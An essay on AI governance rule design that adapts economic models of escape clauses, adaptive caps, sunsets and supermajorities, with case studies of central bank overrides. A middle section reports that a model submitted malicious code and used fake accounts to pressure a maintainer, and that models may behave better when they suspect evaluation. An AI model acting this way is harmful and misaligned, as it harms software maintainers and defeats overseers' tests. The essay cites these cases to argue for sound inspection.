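A government may want to depart from a rule because it knows something the rule-makers do not. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) models an agent who is better informed than the principal who sets the rule, but who always wants to go further than the principal would. The principal can pay for an audit to learn the truth. If audits are impossible, then under fairly standard conditions the best rule is a cap, below which the agent may choose freely. If audits are cheap, the best rule adds an escape clause. The agent may stay under the cap or ask for an audit, and if the audit confirms a large enough need, the agent gets the level that the facts justify, which is still less than the agent would like. An agent whose claim is unfounded faces a penalty.

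Suppose a treaty body caps computing power at 10 units per model. The government knows what level the safety evidence supports and always wants two units more than that. The harm from a wrong level is half the square of the error, and an audit costs 8. Holding the government to 10 units does harm of 2 if the evidence supports 12, and harm of 18 if it supports 16. An audit is therefore worth its cost only if the evidence supports more than 14 units, the level at which the harm equals 8.

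Auditing the largest claims also deters other governments from exaggerating, because one with weak evidence can no longer obtain a high limit that way. But auditing everyone is never optimal, since the principal can always save money by letting the agent choose a modest level without an audit.

Halac and Yared prove that a cap with an escape clause is best if audits are worth using at all and cost less than a certain amount. That amount comes from comparing this rule with one that audits middling claims and lets the largest through unchecked. Under the alternative, governments with middling claims would be tempted to exaggerate. To deter them, the principal would have to set the unchecked levels higher than even those governments want, which is itself harmful. If an audit costs less than the smallest average harm this could do, auditing every large claim is better.

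If audits are more expensive, checking only intermediate claims can be the better rule, because it saves the cost of auditing the largest. For AI safety, that would mean inspecting moderately powerful models and approving the most powerful ones without inspection. This result holds only if the harm from excess is small enough to be worth accepting to save audit fees. The principal must also keep promises it would later prefer to break, such as granting a level that an audit has shown to be too high. If the principal instead does whatever seems best after each audit, the best rule is again the cap with an escape clause, or the cap alone if audits are not worth using.

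A principal who cannot commit will get too many requests. In the example, a government that pays nothing will request an audit whenever the evidence supports more than 10 units, although audits are worthwhile only above 14. A fee of 8 per request raises the government's threshold to about 12.5, and a fee of 16 raises it to 14. A clause can therefore use a fee to discourage weak requests and an audit to judge the rest.

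Drafters can also make claims easier to check. Until 2010, Germany could exceed its deficit limit during a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium". The clause now requires a natural disaster or an emergency outside the government's control that seriously affects public finances, and parliament must approve both its use and a repayment plan. An AI clause that applied when "safety has improved" would invite the same disputes as Germany's old wording.

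### A looser cap or a verified escape

Founders who expect verification to be expensive can set a looser cap, so that fewer governments need to escape it. Beshkar and Bond (2017), in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, analyse this choice for tariffs. A looser cap costs nothing to administer, but governments can use the extra room without good reason. An escape clause limits high tariffs to proven cases, but proving them costs money. As verification becomes more expensive, the best cap therefore stays the same or becomes looser.

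In this model, the government that wants to escape pays for verification. It would still want to escape more often than the agreement should allow, because it ignores the harm its tariff does abroad. The best agreement therefore sets a stricter condition for escape than the government would choose, similar to the WTO's requirement of "serious" injury to a domestic industry.

Governments use room under the cap far more than they use escapes. In 2007, WTO members set tariffs below their caps in 54% of the product lines that Beshkar and Bond examined, while between 1995 and 2010 they began escape-clause cases in only about 0.4%. When a country's tariffs do more harm abroad, the best agreement has, up to a point, a tighter cap and more frequent escapes. Trade data show the same pattern. Pelc, whom Beshkar and Bond cite, similarly found less room under the cap in industries that had used trade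 remedies.

The risks from a frontier model also cross borders, which favours a tight cap with a verified escape. Expensive verification pushes towards a looser cap, but that is acceptable only if states can tolerate what others do under it. In Beshkar and Bond's version without verification, a country whose tariffs do enough harm abroad gets a cap with no spare room. If nobody can check safety claims at a reasonable cost and the possible harm is severe, a rigid limit may also be the best available rule for AI, even though it will sometimes block a safe model.

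### Willingness to pay is poor evidence of safety

A payment shows how badly a government wants to depart from a rule, but proof is needed to show whether its reasons are true. In the trade models, political pressure is the accepted reason for escaping, so a government's willingness to pay is sufficient evidence. The reason for relaxing an AI safety rule would be that the AI model is safe. A government whose leading company has a dangerous but very profitable AI model would pay readily, and one with a harmless model of little commercial value might not.

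A deposit that the government loses if the AI model causes harm would come closer to testing the claim, because a government that knew of a danger would expect to lose its money. But the worst accidents could cost far more than any deposit, and a government that believed a mistaken test result would still pay it. An AI escape clause therefore needs some form of proof. The formal models above assume that an audit has a known cost and always reveals the truth.

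The cost of an audit appears to be rising. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), growing computing costs are squeezing outside testers, some of whom have much less time with models before release. Tests can also endanger outsiders, and precautions against this add to the cost. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) describes the worst case from its July hacking exercise, in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The attempt did no real-world harm, and the institute has since done extensive work on isolating and monitoring its tests.

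The accuracy of the tests is a harder problem. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test for misaligned behaviour. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a good result may reveal little about how it will behave after release.

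The 96% figure measures how often the model considered the possibility, not whether this changed its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) cites a measure from Anthropic that comes closer to showing a change. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, reviewers who examined the model's internal workings linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the effect on behaviour was, or whether it made the model look safer or less safe. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew someone was evaluating them.

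A failed test may be a good enough reason to tighten a rule even when a passed test is too weak a reason to loosen one. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran simulated versions of the July exercise. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation.

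### A request to release a restricted model

Suppose a treaty restricts access to a powerful model to vetted organisations. One member government asks to release it to the public, citing new tests in which the model no longer attacks outside systems. The government wants the release and the developer would profit from it, so neither should verify the claim. An inspectorate that answers to all the members would have to run its own tests, with access to the model's reasoning and to a version without safeguards.

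The numbers here are illustrative. Releasing a safe model is worth 100 to the members together, releasing an unsafe one loses them 900, and the inspection costs 15. Before the inspection, the inspectors think there is a 20% chance that the model is unsafe. Releasing it unchecked would lose 100 on average, so without an inspection the members should refuse the release.

If the inspectors' test passes 95% of safe models and only 10% of unsafe ones, releasing a model that passes is worthwhile. Testing models and releasing only those that pass gains 58 on average, or 43 after paying for the inspection. The table shows what happens if some unsafe models recognise the test and behave well enough to pass. It uses the 43% and 96% figures as pessimistic stand-ins because nobody has measured how often models conceal dangerous behaviour in this way.

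| Unsafe models that hide their behaviour | Chance that a model that passes is unsafe | Average gain from releasing after a pass, before inspection costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6% | 58 |
| 43% | 11% | −12 |
| 96% | 20% | −98 |

In the bottom row, a pass barely changes the inspectors' beliefs about whether the model is safe. The members should refuse whatever the result, so the inspection wastes money. An inspection that costs 15 is worthwhile only if fewer than about a third of unsafe models pass. Halac and Yared note that a sufficiently inaccurate audit is equivalent to burning money. If almost every model passes, a government that submits to the test shows only that it will bear the cost, and the demand for proof works as a badly designed price.

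The inspectors can be wrong even with the better test. They would reject a safe model in 4% of requests, losing 100 each time, although a later test can correct the mistake. They would pass an unsafe model in 2% of requests. If the developer runs that model on its own computers, the members can demand that it restrict access again, but that won't undo any harm already done. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies. The requesting government may have paid the inspection fee of 15, but all the members bear the loss of 900.

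A government could also repeat its request until an unsafe model passes a test by chance. A model with a 10% chance of passing each test has a 41% chance of passing at least one of five, if the results are independent. A waiting period after each refusal, or a fee that rises with each request, would discourage this. The inspectors should also count earlier failures as evidence when they judge a new request.

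Finally, the inspection may produce no clear answer. Halac and Yared point out that the rule must specify what happens in that case. For this request, the safer default is to keep the model restricted, because the members can still release it later.

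## Models of sunsets, staged limits and supermajorities while evidence arrives

The inspectors in that example had one request and one set of test results. But evidence about a new technology usually arrives over years, so founders must also decide which rule applies in the meantime and what happens if nobody acts on the evidence.

### Waiting when harm is permanent

Waiting for evidence is most valuable when nobody can undo a release, but it also means people go without a technology that may turn out to be safe.

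Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, weigh the two in a model of an economy with many sectors. Each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw that would eventually cause a disaster, and some sectors could not then switch back. A sector should adopt once its extra output this year exceeds

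μ × λ × η × (the lasting loss to a sector that cannot switch back)

Here μ is the current probability that the flaw exists, λ is the yearly rate at which an existing flaw would cause a disaster, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. Every year without a disaster lowers μ, so more sectors should adopt, starting with those that would suffer least.

In the paper's main example, μ starts at 20%, a flaw takes 20 years on average to cause a disaster, half of the sectors could not switch back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. Adoption should start slowly, then accelerate, and reach every sector after about 40 years.

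That timetable assumes that the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%. If the new one improves by 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and a short delay sacrifices little compared with the benefits society gets later if there is no flaw. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be small relative to output.

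The timetable also depends heavily on how long a flaw stays hidden. If a disaster would arrive after two years on average instead of 20, the same formula with 2.6% growth gives full adoption after about 12 years.

In this model, companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is a regulatory sandbox, which lets low-risk sectors adopt freely and places the others under a prohibition with a sunset clause, ending on a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some policy of this kind beats having no regulation. A fixed date works in the model because, as long as no disaster occurs, μ falls on a schedule that the regulator can calculate in advance. AI evidence follows no such schedule, since test scores can more than double in ten weeks. A prohibition with an end date chosen years ahead could expire just after tests had revealed a new danger.

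### Learning through use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the flaw becomes apparent over time, whether or not any sector has adopted the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this lab learning and contrasts it with learning by doing, where harm is discovered only if people use the technology. In Gans's two-period model, the chance of detecting a real harm in the first period equals the level of adoption.

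The table shows the best level of adoption in the first period for one example. Full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 4. Society values the second period at 90% of the first.

| Chance that the technology is harmful | Nothing to learn | Use reveals harm; adoption reversible | Use reveals harm; adoption irreversible | Laboratory detects harm half the time; adoption irreversible |
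|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At a 27% chance of harm, full adoption leaves society slightly worse off on average in the first period. If adoption is reversible, that loss is worth accepting, because society will discover any harm and stop. If adoption is irreversible, partial adoption is best, because it gives a fair chance of detecting harm while limiting the harm society could not undo. This supports staged releases. But if a laboratory can detect harm without any release, society should wait even when it is fairly optimistic.

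The right kind of limit therefore depends on where the evidence will come from. Gans notes that laboratories can find direct effects but may miss how people respond, as when a social media algorithm looks harmless at first and later changes behaviour. Before an AI model is released, testers can measure whether it helps someone design a pathogen, but they would find it much harder to predict how a generation of students will study once they all have it. Strict testing before release suits the first risk, and a staged release suits the second.

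Learning through use also requires early harm to be small enough to survive. Gans assumes that damage grows in proportion to adoption, so a limited release can do only limited damage. This assumption is reasonable for harms like poor advice or lost jobs, but a single user with a dangerous enough model could cause a catastrophe even during a limited release.

### A cap that moves with the evidence

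*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back. Scaling up reveals information (learning by doing), and so does the passage of time (which Koh and Sanguanmoo call learning by waiting). The two can interact. For example, a side effect may become visible only after many people have used a product for several years. The company may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks because other people bear part of the harm or because it captures an outsized share of the gains.

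The regulator can tax, subsidise or forbid any path the company might take. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend that it set an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how quickly it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. It uses that path as a cap, lets the company choose any level below the cap without charge, and adjusts the cap as it learns.

Suppose a company has an AI model with a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a year's experience will show whether it is. The company can keep the model closed, release it to vetted users or release it to the public, and it cannot withdraw a release. The table gives the yearly value to society.

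| | Closed | Vetted users | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is safe | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Model is dangerous | 0 | −10 | −60 |

A regulator in charge of the model would release it to vetted users in the first year and to the public in the second if it proved safe. This plan is worth 11.5 on average over two years, compared with 6 for an immediate public release and 9 for keeping the model closed for the first year. The cap therefore limits release to vetted users in the first year and rises in the second if the evidence is reassuring.

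Suppose the company receives all the benefits but bears only a tenth of the harm. It would prefer an immediate public release, so it goes as far as the cap allows, and society gets 11.5 on average. If the company can tell from the start whether its model is dangerous, it keeps a dangerous one closed, because releasing it would bring the company no benefit and a tenth of the harm. Society's average then rises to 13.5. More generally, a company that likes risk more than society does will hold back only when society would want it to.

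Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy offers a better worst case, whatever the company knows and however much it likes risk. If the company knows nothing extra, no policy can beat the regulator's own best plan, which is worth 11.5 here. The cap never does worse than that on average, but fees can:

- A fee of 4 for an early public release would deter this company, which would gain 3.5 from one. A company that bore almost none of the harm would gain nearly 4.5, so it would pay the fee and release.
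- A fee of 5 for releasing to vetted users would make this company keep the model closed for the first year, and society's average would drop to 9.

The guarantee holds only on average across everything the company might know, so it allows bad outcomes in particular cases. If private tests raised the chance of danger to 50%, this company would still release to vetted users, although the expected outcome for society would be 7.5 worse than if the model stayed closed. The cap gives the company no reason to reveal those tests, so a regulator would still need its own inspections or a duty to disclose. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), a similar cap becomes a fixed quota if the regulator learns nothing, so the flexibility of such a regime depends on what its inspectors can find out.

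The cap is also the only time-consistent policy with this worst-case guarantee, at least when the technology has a finite number of levels. A policy is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where it could switch to another that does at least as well against every possible company and better against some. A bonus of 3 for releasing to vetted users would not be time-consistent. It would preserve the guarantee of 11.5, but it would also persuade a company that knew its model was dangerous to release it, so the regulator would do better to cancel the bonus when it came due.

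Koh and Sanguanmoo conclude that a regulator can carry out the cap without binding itself in advance. Their regulator has the same aims throughout, so this does not solve the political problem that delegated regimes address. A minister who comes to want a popular release before an election would raise the cap against the evidence. An adaptive cap still needs an independent body to move it, or some deterrent to a government overriding it.

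### Fixing the risk or fixing the date

Slower development may also give researchers time to make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that an adaptive cap is still the best policy when it does. But the right speed then depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured for AI.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies two promises that a regulator might make under uncertainty. A risk ceiling limits the chance of a catastrophe in any month, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A development deadline limits how many months late any new level of capability may arrive, so that a rival country does not pull ahead.

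Gan's scenario uses the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to progress from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that period. The deadline allows 12 months of delay, so development can take up to 30 months. The ceiling is about 4.9% a month for the three leading companies together.

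Without new safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes and uses all the computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the work takes at least 17 months. At less than 57% of that productivity, the work would take more than 30 months, and no policy could keep both promises.

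Gan finds a policy that keeps both if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. The companies spend the first year only on safety research, then repeat the original development path. By then computing power has grown, so development needs a smaller share of it and safety research can continue alongside. At 69% productivity, this policy reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. Whether any policy works between 57% and 69% is an open question.

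A regulator that cannot guarantee both a ceiling on risk and a fixed delay has to choose between them. If it enforces the ceiling by slowing development, the delay depends on how productive safety research is: 12 months at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter. If the regulator instead fixes how companies divide their computing power, it can guarantee the delay but not the level of risk. One such rule allocates 7.7% of computing power to capability research, 25% to safety research and the rest to customers, and the delay is always 12 months. If the safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points because dangerous models are in use for longer.

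Sunset clauses and relaxation conditions both involve a choice between ending a limit on a set date and ending it when developers pass a safety test. With a set date, companies know when the limit will end, but it will end however dangerous their models are by then. Waiting for a passed test gives more certainty about the danger, but the limit could last years longer than anyone planned.

The 75% figure is a judgment, and Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5% to 10%. A lower figure leaves the productivity thresholds unchanged, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. A ceiling also needs careful wording, because a low monthly limit can allow a high total risk. If the three companies' combined risk stayed at a limit of 4.9% a month for 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77%.

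*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, finds that in most of the cases tested, a government gains little by waiting to learn how well safety research works before it fixes a rule. A regulator that commits early to constant shares of computing power does almost as well as one that already knows how well the research works, unless safety research also makes the models more capable.

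### What an expiry date changes

Gersen (2007) observes in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. This difference matters because passing legislation takes so much time and bargaining.

A review clause can produce the same evidence as a sunset clause, but only a sunset clause forces the rule's supporters to find time for a vote and win it. Alexander Hamilton defended the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding because it would make Congress debate the army and vote in front of the electorate at least every two years, giving the opposition a regular occasion to warn the public.

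An expiry date also lets the US president or a single chamber of Congress end a law by blocking its renewal. In the first US Congress, some members thought that a tax on imports did not need an expiry date, since a later Congress could always repeal the tax. Elbridge Gerry replied that the president or a single chamber could block the repeal.

Gersen favours temporary laws for newly recognised risks because they give legislators a set time to use what they have learned. But Gersen also doubts that Hamilton's argument always holds, since a temporary law may be easier to pass and legislators may examine it less closely when they renew it. Kysar (2011) is more critical, arguing in *Lasting legislation* that sunsets do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility and that they harm the political process. In the United States, Congress let a ten-year ban on certain assault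 weapons lapse in 2004, but renewed most of the expiring parts of the USA PATRIOT Act, a counterterrorism law, in 2006. Neither outcome shows whether legislators had learned from the evidence.

Sunsets also mean repeated lobbying. A company that dislikes a rule has to build a coalition to repeal it if it is permanent, but only has to delay the renewal if it is temporary. If each renewal has an independent 90% chance of success, a rule renewed every three years has a 35% chance of surviving its ten renewals over 30 years, while a rule renewed every ten years has a 73% chance of surviving its three.

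Some legislators may benefit from sunset clauses. The blog post *Political Veto Points and the Politics of Drift* quotes a prediction that wealthy beneficiaries of temporary US tax cuts would press hard for an extension and help fund the campaigns of the party that supported it. AI companies could likewise become regular donors to the legislators who decide whether to renew a licensing law.

Uncertainty about renewal can discourage investment even if the rule is eventually renewed. Suppose a company can spend 60 on a testing laboratory that would save it 10 a year in compliance costs for eight years, as long as the rule applies. If the rule is permanent, the company saves 80, so it builds the laboratory. If the rule expires after three years and has a 50% chance of a five-year renewal, the company expects to save only 55 and does not build. *The pivotal politics of temporary legislation*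 (2015) treats expectations about renewal as being as important as renewal itself.

The article *After the sunset* argues that expired laws can keep influencing behaviour that never depended on enforcement. A developer might keep testing its models because its staff and customers had come to expect it, but it would have less reason to keep delaying profitable releases.

### Who can block a change

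In political science, a veto player is anyone whose agreement is necessary for a change. Adding veto players, or widening the disagreement between them, usually leaves fewer changes that they will all accept. A supermajority rule creates veto players within a legislature.

Suppose that the laxest of 100 legislators wants AI rules with a strictness of 1, the next wants 2, and so on up to 100. If any change needs 51 votes, the legislature can alter every rule except one set at 50 or 51. If any change needs 67 votes, it cannot alter a rule set anywhere from 34 to 67, because the 34 laxest members can block any tightening and the 34 strictest can block any loosening.

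A rule's effect may change even when nobody can change the rule. A cap on computing power becomes laxer when developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. Callander and Krehbiel (2014), in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, call this drift. They model a legislature that needs a supermajority to pass a law and can either set a policy itself or let an agency choose one. Between the model's two periods, the world changes so that the same policy produces a different outcome.

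In the 100-seat example, suppose the rule's effective strictness is 50 and drift will move it to 40 or 60 with equal probability. The legislature cannot correct either result, because both lie between 34 and 67. If each member's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and what the member wants, this drift adds 100 to every member's expected loss. An agency that kept the effective strictness at 50 would remove that added loss. Members can therefore agree to delegate the rule even when they could not agree on any change to it.

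The agency's own preferences still matter. If it would hold strictness at 52, enough members (74) prefer delegation to a fixed rule for the proposal to pass. If it would hold strictness at 55, only 58 do, and the proposal fails.

Callander and Krehbiel argue that delegation works because the supermajority rule that stops legislators from correcting drift themselves also stops them from interfering when an agency corrects it. However, they find that drift rarely disappears completely, because the winning coalition can gain at the others' expense by limiting the agency's discretion. They also assume that the agency observes changes in the world perfectly. If an AI regulator misread the evidence, the same supermajority rule would prevent the legislature from correcting the mistake.

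### The same threshold with different defaults

Suppose 55 of the 100 members want to keep a safety rule, 45 want to relax it, and everyone votes. The result depends on what the law requires.

| Arrangement | Result with 55 supporters | Fewest supporters the rule needs |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule; 51 votes to relax it | Survives | 50 |
| Rule expires; 51 votes to renew it | Survives | 51 |
| Permanent rule; 67 votes to relax it | Survives | 34 |
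| Rule expires; 67 votes to renew it | Lapses | 67 |
| Rule not yet in force; 67 votes to adopt it | Fails | 67 |

In a 100-member body, adding an expiry date raises the number of supporters a rule needs to stay in force by one under a simple majority and by 33 under a 67-vote threshold. A permanent rule that takes 67 votes to relax survives with 34 supporters, but if renewal takes 67 votes, a rule with 66 supporters expires. A 67-vote threshold for tightening would also stop 55 members from passing a new, stricter rule.

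The threshold also affects bargaining, because supporters who need 67 votes for renewal must win over 12 opponents, who can demand exemptions in return. If the law requires 67 of all 100 seats, each absence helps whichever side benefits from the default. Requiring two thirds of the votes cast avoids this effect.

A supermajority rule is also only as strong as the procedure for changing it. If 51 members can repeal the 67-vote requirement, the same 51 can then relax the safety rule. Entrenching the requirement in a constitution would prevent this but make a badly chosen threshold hard to correct.

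Founders who mainly fear hasty releases could make the safety rule permanent, require 67 votes to relax it and allow 51 to tighten it. The rule would then stay in place even if 60 members correctly concluded from new tests that it was unnecessary, so the regulator should be able to loosen its own limits as evidence improves. Emergency restrictions could expire after six months unless 51 members renewed them, so that a false alarm would not tighten the rules permanently.

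Founders who mainly fear a regulator that never gives up its powers might require 67 votes to renew those powers. Both groups could describe their law as requiring a two-thirds majority, although one law would protect the safety rules and the other would tend to end them. Whether the vote is to keep or end the rules, and what happens if it fails, matters as much as the size of the threshold.

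## Cases in which governments could overrule an independent body

In Lohmann's model, the government can override the central banker but never does, because the banker concedes just enough to prevent it. The Canadian and Australian governments have such a power over monetary policy, and neither has used it in about sixty years. Canadian legislatures can also override the courts on many questions of rights, and several provinces have done so since 2018. In 2011, the US health secretary overruled the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines are safe enough to sell.

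### The Coyne affair and Canada's directive power

For its first three decades, the Bank of Canada operated under a law that left unclear who had final authority over monetary policy. Its governor in the late 1950s, James Coyne, criticised John Diefenbaker's government in speeches, and the government publicly called his policy too restrictive. The government had no formal power to order a different policy, so it tried to remove him. *Don't Take It for Granted* (Kronick, Ambler and Koeppl, 2025) recounts that in May 1961 the government introduced a short bill declaring the governor's post vacant. The House of Commons, where the government had a large majority, passed the bill, but the Senate, controlled by the opposition Liberals, rejected it. Coyne then resigned anyway.

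The government therefore got its way even though its bill failed. Because it could not change one policy, it attacked the office that made the policy, which damaged the bank's independence more than an order about interest rates would have.

Coyne's successor, Louis Rasminsky, accepted the job only on condition that the government clarify who was ultimately responsible. This led in 1967 to section 14 of the Bank of Canada Act, which requires the finance minister and the governor to consult regularly. If they still disagree, the minister can, with cabinet approval, give the governor a written directive in specific terms and for a stated period, and the bank must comply. The minister must publish the directive and the government's reasons in the official gazette and put them before Parliament within 15 days, or within 15 days of its return if it is not sitting. No minister has ever issued such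 a directive.

There is also an unwritten understanding that the governor would resign immediately if the government issued a directive. This makes a directive politically harder to issue, because a resignation is news even to people who do not follow interest rates. How much harder depends on the governor. A government that issued a directive to a widely trusted governor would lose someone who reassured investors, but Diefenbaker's government wanted Coyne gone and would have welcomed his resignation. The understanding also gives governors a personal reason to compromise, since they may lose their jobs if they refuse.

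Kronick and colleagues think that a government could abuse the power in the current political climate, and they compare four options:

- Parliament could leave section 14 alone. Voters would keep control over a bank that persistently failed, but a government could also use the power for short-term political gain.
- Parliament could repeal it and rely on the government's power to dismiss a governor for lack of "good behaviour". A governor could contest a dismissal in court, and the economy would suffer from the long uncertainty.
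- Parliament could allow a directive only after the bank had missed its inflation target for some time and the governor had explained why in writing. This would turn the override into something close to an escape clause, but Parliament would first have to write the target into the Act.
- The minister could have to bring the directive to Parliament as a motion before issuing it.

They prefer the last option, a motion in Parliament. At present the minister explains the directive to Parliament only after issuing it, when the policy has already changed. A motion would let the opposition criticize the plan, and investors sell Canadian bonds, while the government could still back down.

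### Australia's version and the fight over repealing it

Australia's Reserve Bank Act of 1959 has a more elaborate procedure, which Morris (2025), in *Against Increased Central Bank Independence in Australia*, sets out in detail. Under section 11:

1. The treasurer and the bank's board try to reach agreement.
2. If they cannot, the board gives the treasurer a written statement of its position.
3. The treasurer may recommend a policy to the governor-general, who decides on the advice of the government's ministers.
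4. The treasurer informs the bank of the decision and confirms that the government accepts responsibility for it.
5. The bank carries out the policy.
6. The treasurer gives both houses of Parliament the order, the government's explanation of the disagreement and the bank's own statement.

The last step goes further than the Canadian law, because Parliament receives the bank's case in the bank's own words. In a 1996 agreement, the treasurer and the incoming governor called the procedure "politically demanding" and argued that this strengthened the bank's independence.

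Nobody has used section 11, but at least two politicians have threatened to. In 1982 John Howard, then treasurer, wanted the bank to release some of the deposits that commercial banks had to keep with it, on condition that they lent the money to home buyers. The departing governor, Harold Knight, warned that a formal request would start a "civil war" between the bank and the government. Howard made the request anyway and announced it. The new governor, Robert Johnston, suggested other ways to help home buyers, and Howard asked whether the bank was refusing, which raised the possibility of an override. The bank then agreed.

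Paul Keating, a later treasurer and prime minister, threatened to use the power to make the bank raise interest rates, and says the threat worked. In the standard models, it is the government that wants looser policy. But Keating's account may be self-serving. In 1989 he also said the central bankers "do what I say", and Bernie Fraser, who later ran the bank, pointed out that Keating had also complained about decisions the bank made against the government's wishes.

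In 2023 an official review recommended abolishing the override. It acknowledged that no government had ever used the power and that the bank already set interest rates independently. But it argued that this rested on a convention that a future government might ignore, and that even a threat to use the power could undermine the bank's work. It also argued that removing the power would make the commitment to low inflation more credible. The Labor government introduced a bill to abolish the override, with the initial support of the conservative opposition.

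Morris argues for keeping the override. Raising interest rates to control inflation puts some people out of work and restrains wages, so it shifts income from workers to owners of capital. Morris thinks people whom voters can remove should have the final say over choices with such large effects on who gains and who loses. Morris also regards the threat of an override as useful, because it makes the bank and the treasurer talk before either does anything drastic, and reduces the risk that a small group of experts will all make the same mistake. Parliamentary committees mostly examine decisions after the bank has made them.

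The left-wing Greens opposed repeal from the start because they wanted elected politicians to have a say over interest rates. The conservative opposition withdrew its support as living costs stayed high and the 2025 election approached, arguing that the bank's independence should not be absolute. The bill did not remove the power. A separate reform gave control of interest rates to a new board whose members must not take direction from anyone. However, the reform made the rule against taking direction subject to the rest of the Act, including section 11.

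Both sides of this dispute believe that threats influence the bank, and the two known threats support different sides. Howard wanted cheaper housing loans, the kind of favour to voters that an independent central bank is supposed to prevent. Keating, if the account is accurate, used his threat to push a slow bank towards fighting inflation. Morris's argument about jobs and wages would hold even if nobody had made a threat. But neither side's case removes a flaw in section 11, which requires written reasons and tabled documents only when a government completes the procedure. A treasurer can therefore threaten to use it without meeting either requirement.

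### What an unused power proves

Canada has had its directive power since 1967, and Australia's Reserve Bank has operated under section 11 since 1960. That makes about 125 years between them without an override. If the chance of one had been the same every year, it was probably below 2.4% a year. This is a limit on open overrides only. At least four explanations fit the same record:

- The bank gives way whenever the government objects strongly enough, as in Lohmann's model.
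- An override would cost so much that no government would ever use it, and the bank can ignore the possibility.
- The bank and the government rarely disagree by much.
- Governments get what they want by cheaper means.

The government has considerable influence in the first case and none in the second. Accounts of private disagreements are better evidence of which case applies than the number of overrides. The Howard episode fits the first case, since the bank gave way after the treasurer hinted at an override. But such accounts usually come from participants who had a reason to tell them. They also miss cases in which the governor knew the government's limits and stayed within them, because no disagreement took place.

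Evidence from Canada supports the fourth explanation. The government and the Bank of Canada renew their agreement on the inflation target every five years, and the 2021 version kept the 2% target but added language about supporting maximum employment. In September 2023 the finance minister and three provincial premiers commented publicly on the bank's decision to hold its interest rate at 5%. Neither step required a directive or led to a governor losing his job.

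### A legislative override that expires

Section 33 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, known as the notwithstanding clause, gives legislatures an override that they have used. The Charter has been part of Canada's constitution since 1982, and courts can normally strike down laws that violate it. Under section 33, the federal Parliament or a provincial legislature can declare in a law that the law will operate despite certain Charter rights. An ordinary majority is enough. The declaration expires after at most five years, but the legislature can renew it any number of times.

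The power covers freedom of religion and expression, legal rights such as protection from arbitrary arrest, and the general right to equality. It does not cover the right to vote, the right to move between provinces or language rights. The Department of Justice Canada's *Section 33* (1999), a commentary that the department still updates, describes the requirement as purely formal. A legislature need not give reasons or say which rights it expects the law to infringe, and can list every section the clause covers.

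The Canadian federal government accepted the notwithstanding clause in November 1981 to reach an agreement with nine of the ten provinces. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau agreed to let the clause apply to fundamental freedoms only if each use expired after five years. Elections in Canada are at most five years apart, so voters can almost always judge the government before a renewal.

Many people at the time expected political pressure to keep use of the clause rare. *The Notwithstanding Clause of the Charter* (Brosseau and Dodsworth, 2024) includes several of their predictions. Gérard La Forest, later a Supreme Court judge, thought that openly setting aside the Charter would be unpopular. The constitutional scholar Peter Hogg added that five years would often bring a new government, which would reconsider the override. But the western premiers who had insisted on the clause wanted it to let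 elected legislatures keep the final say over important social questions, rather than serve only as a last resort.

Quebec, which had not signed the agreement, proved the predictions wrong almost at once. As a protest, its legislature added the clause to every law already in force and to each new one it passed from 1982 to 1985. The expected political backlash depended on voters' attachment to the Charter, which was weak where the government had rejected the whole settlement. The practice largely ended after 1985, the year the province changed government, and the legislature let the blanket override expire.

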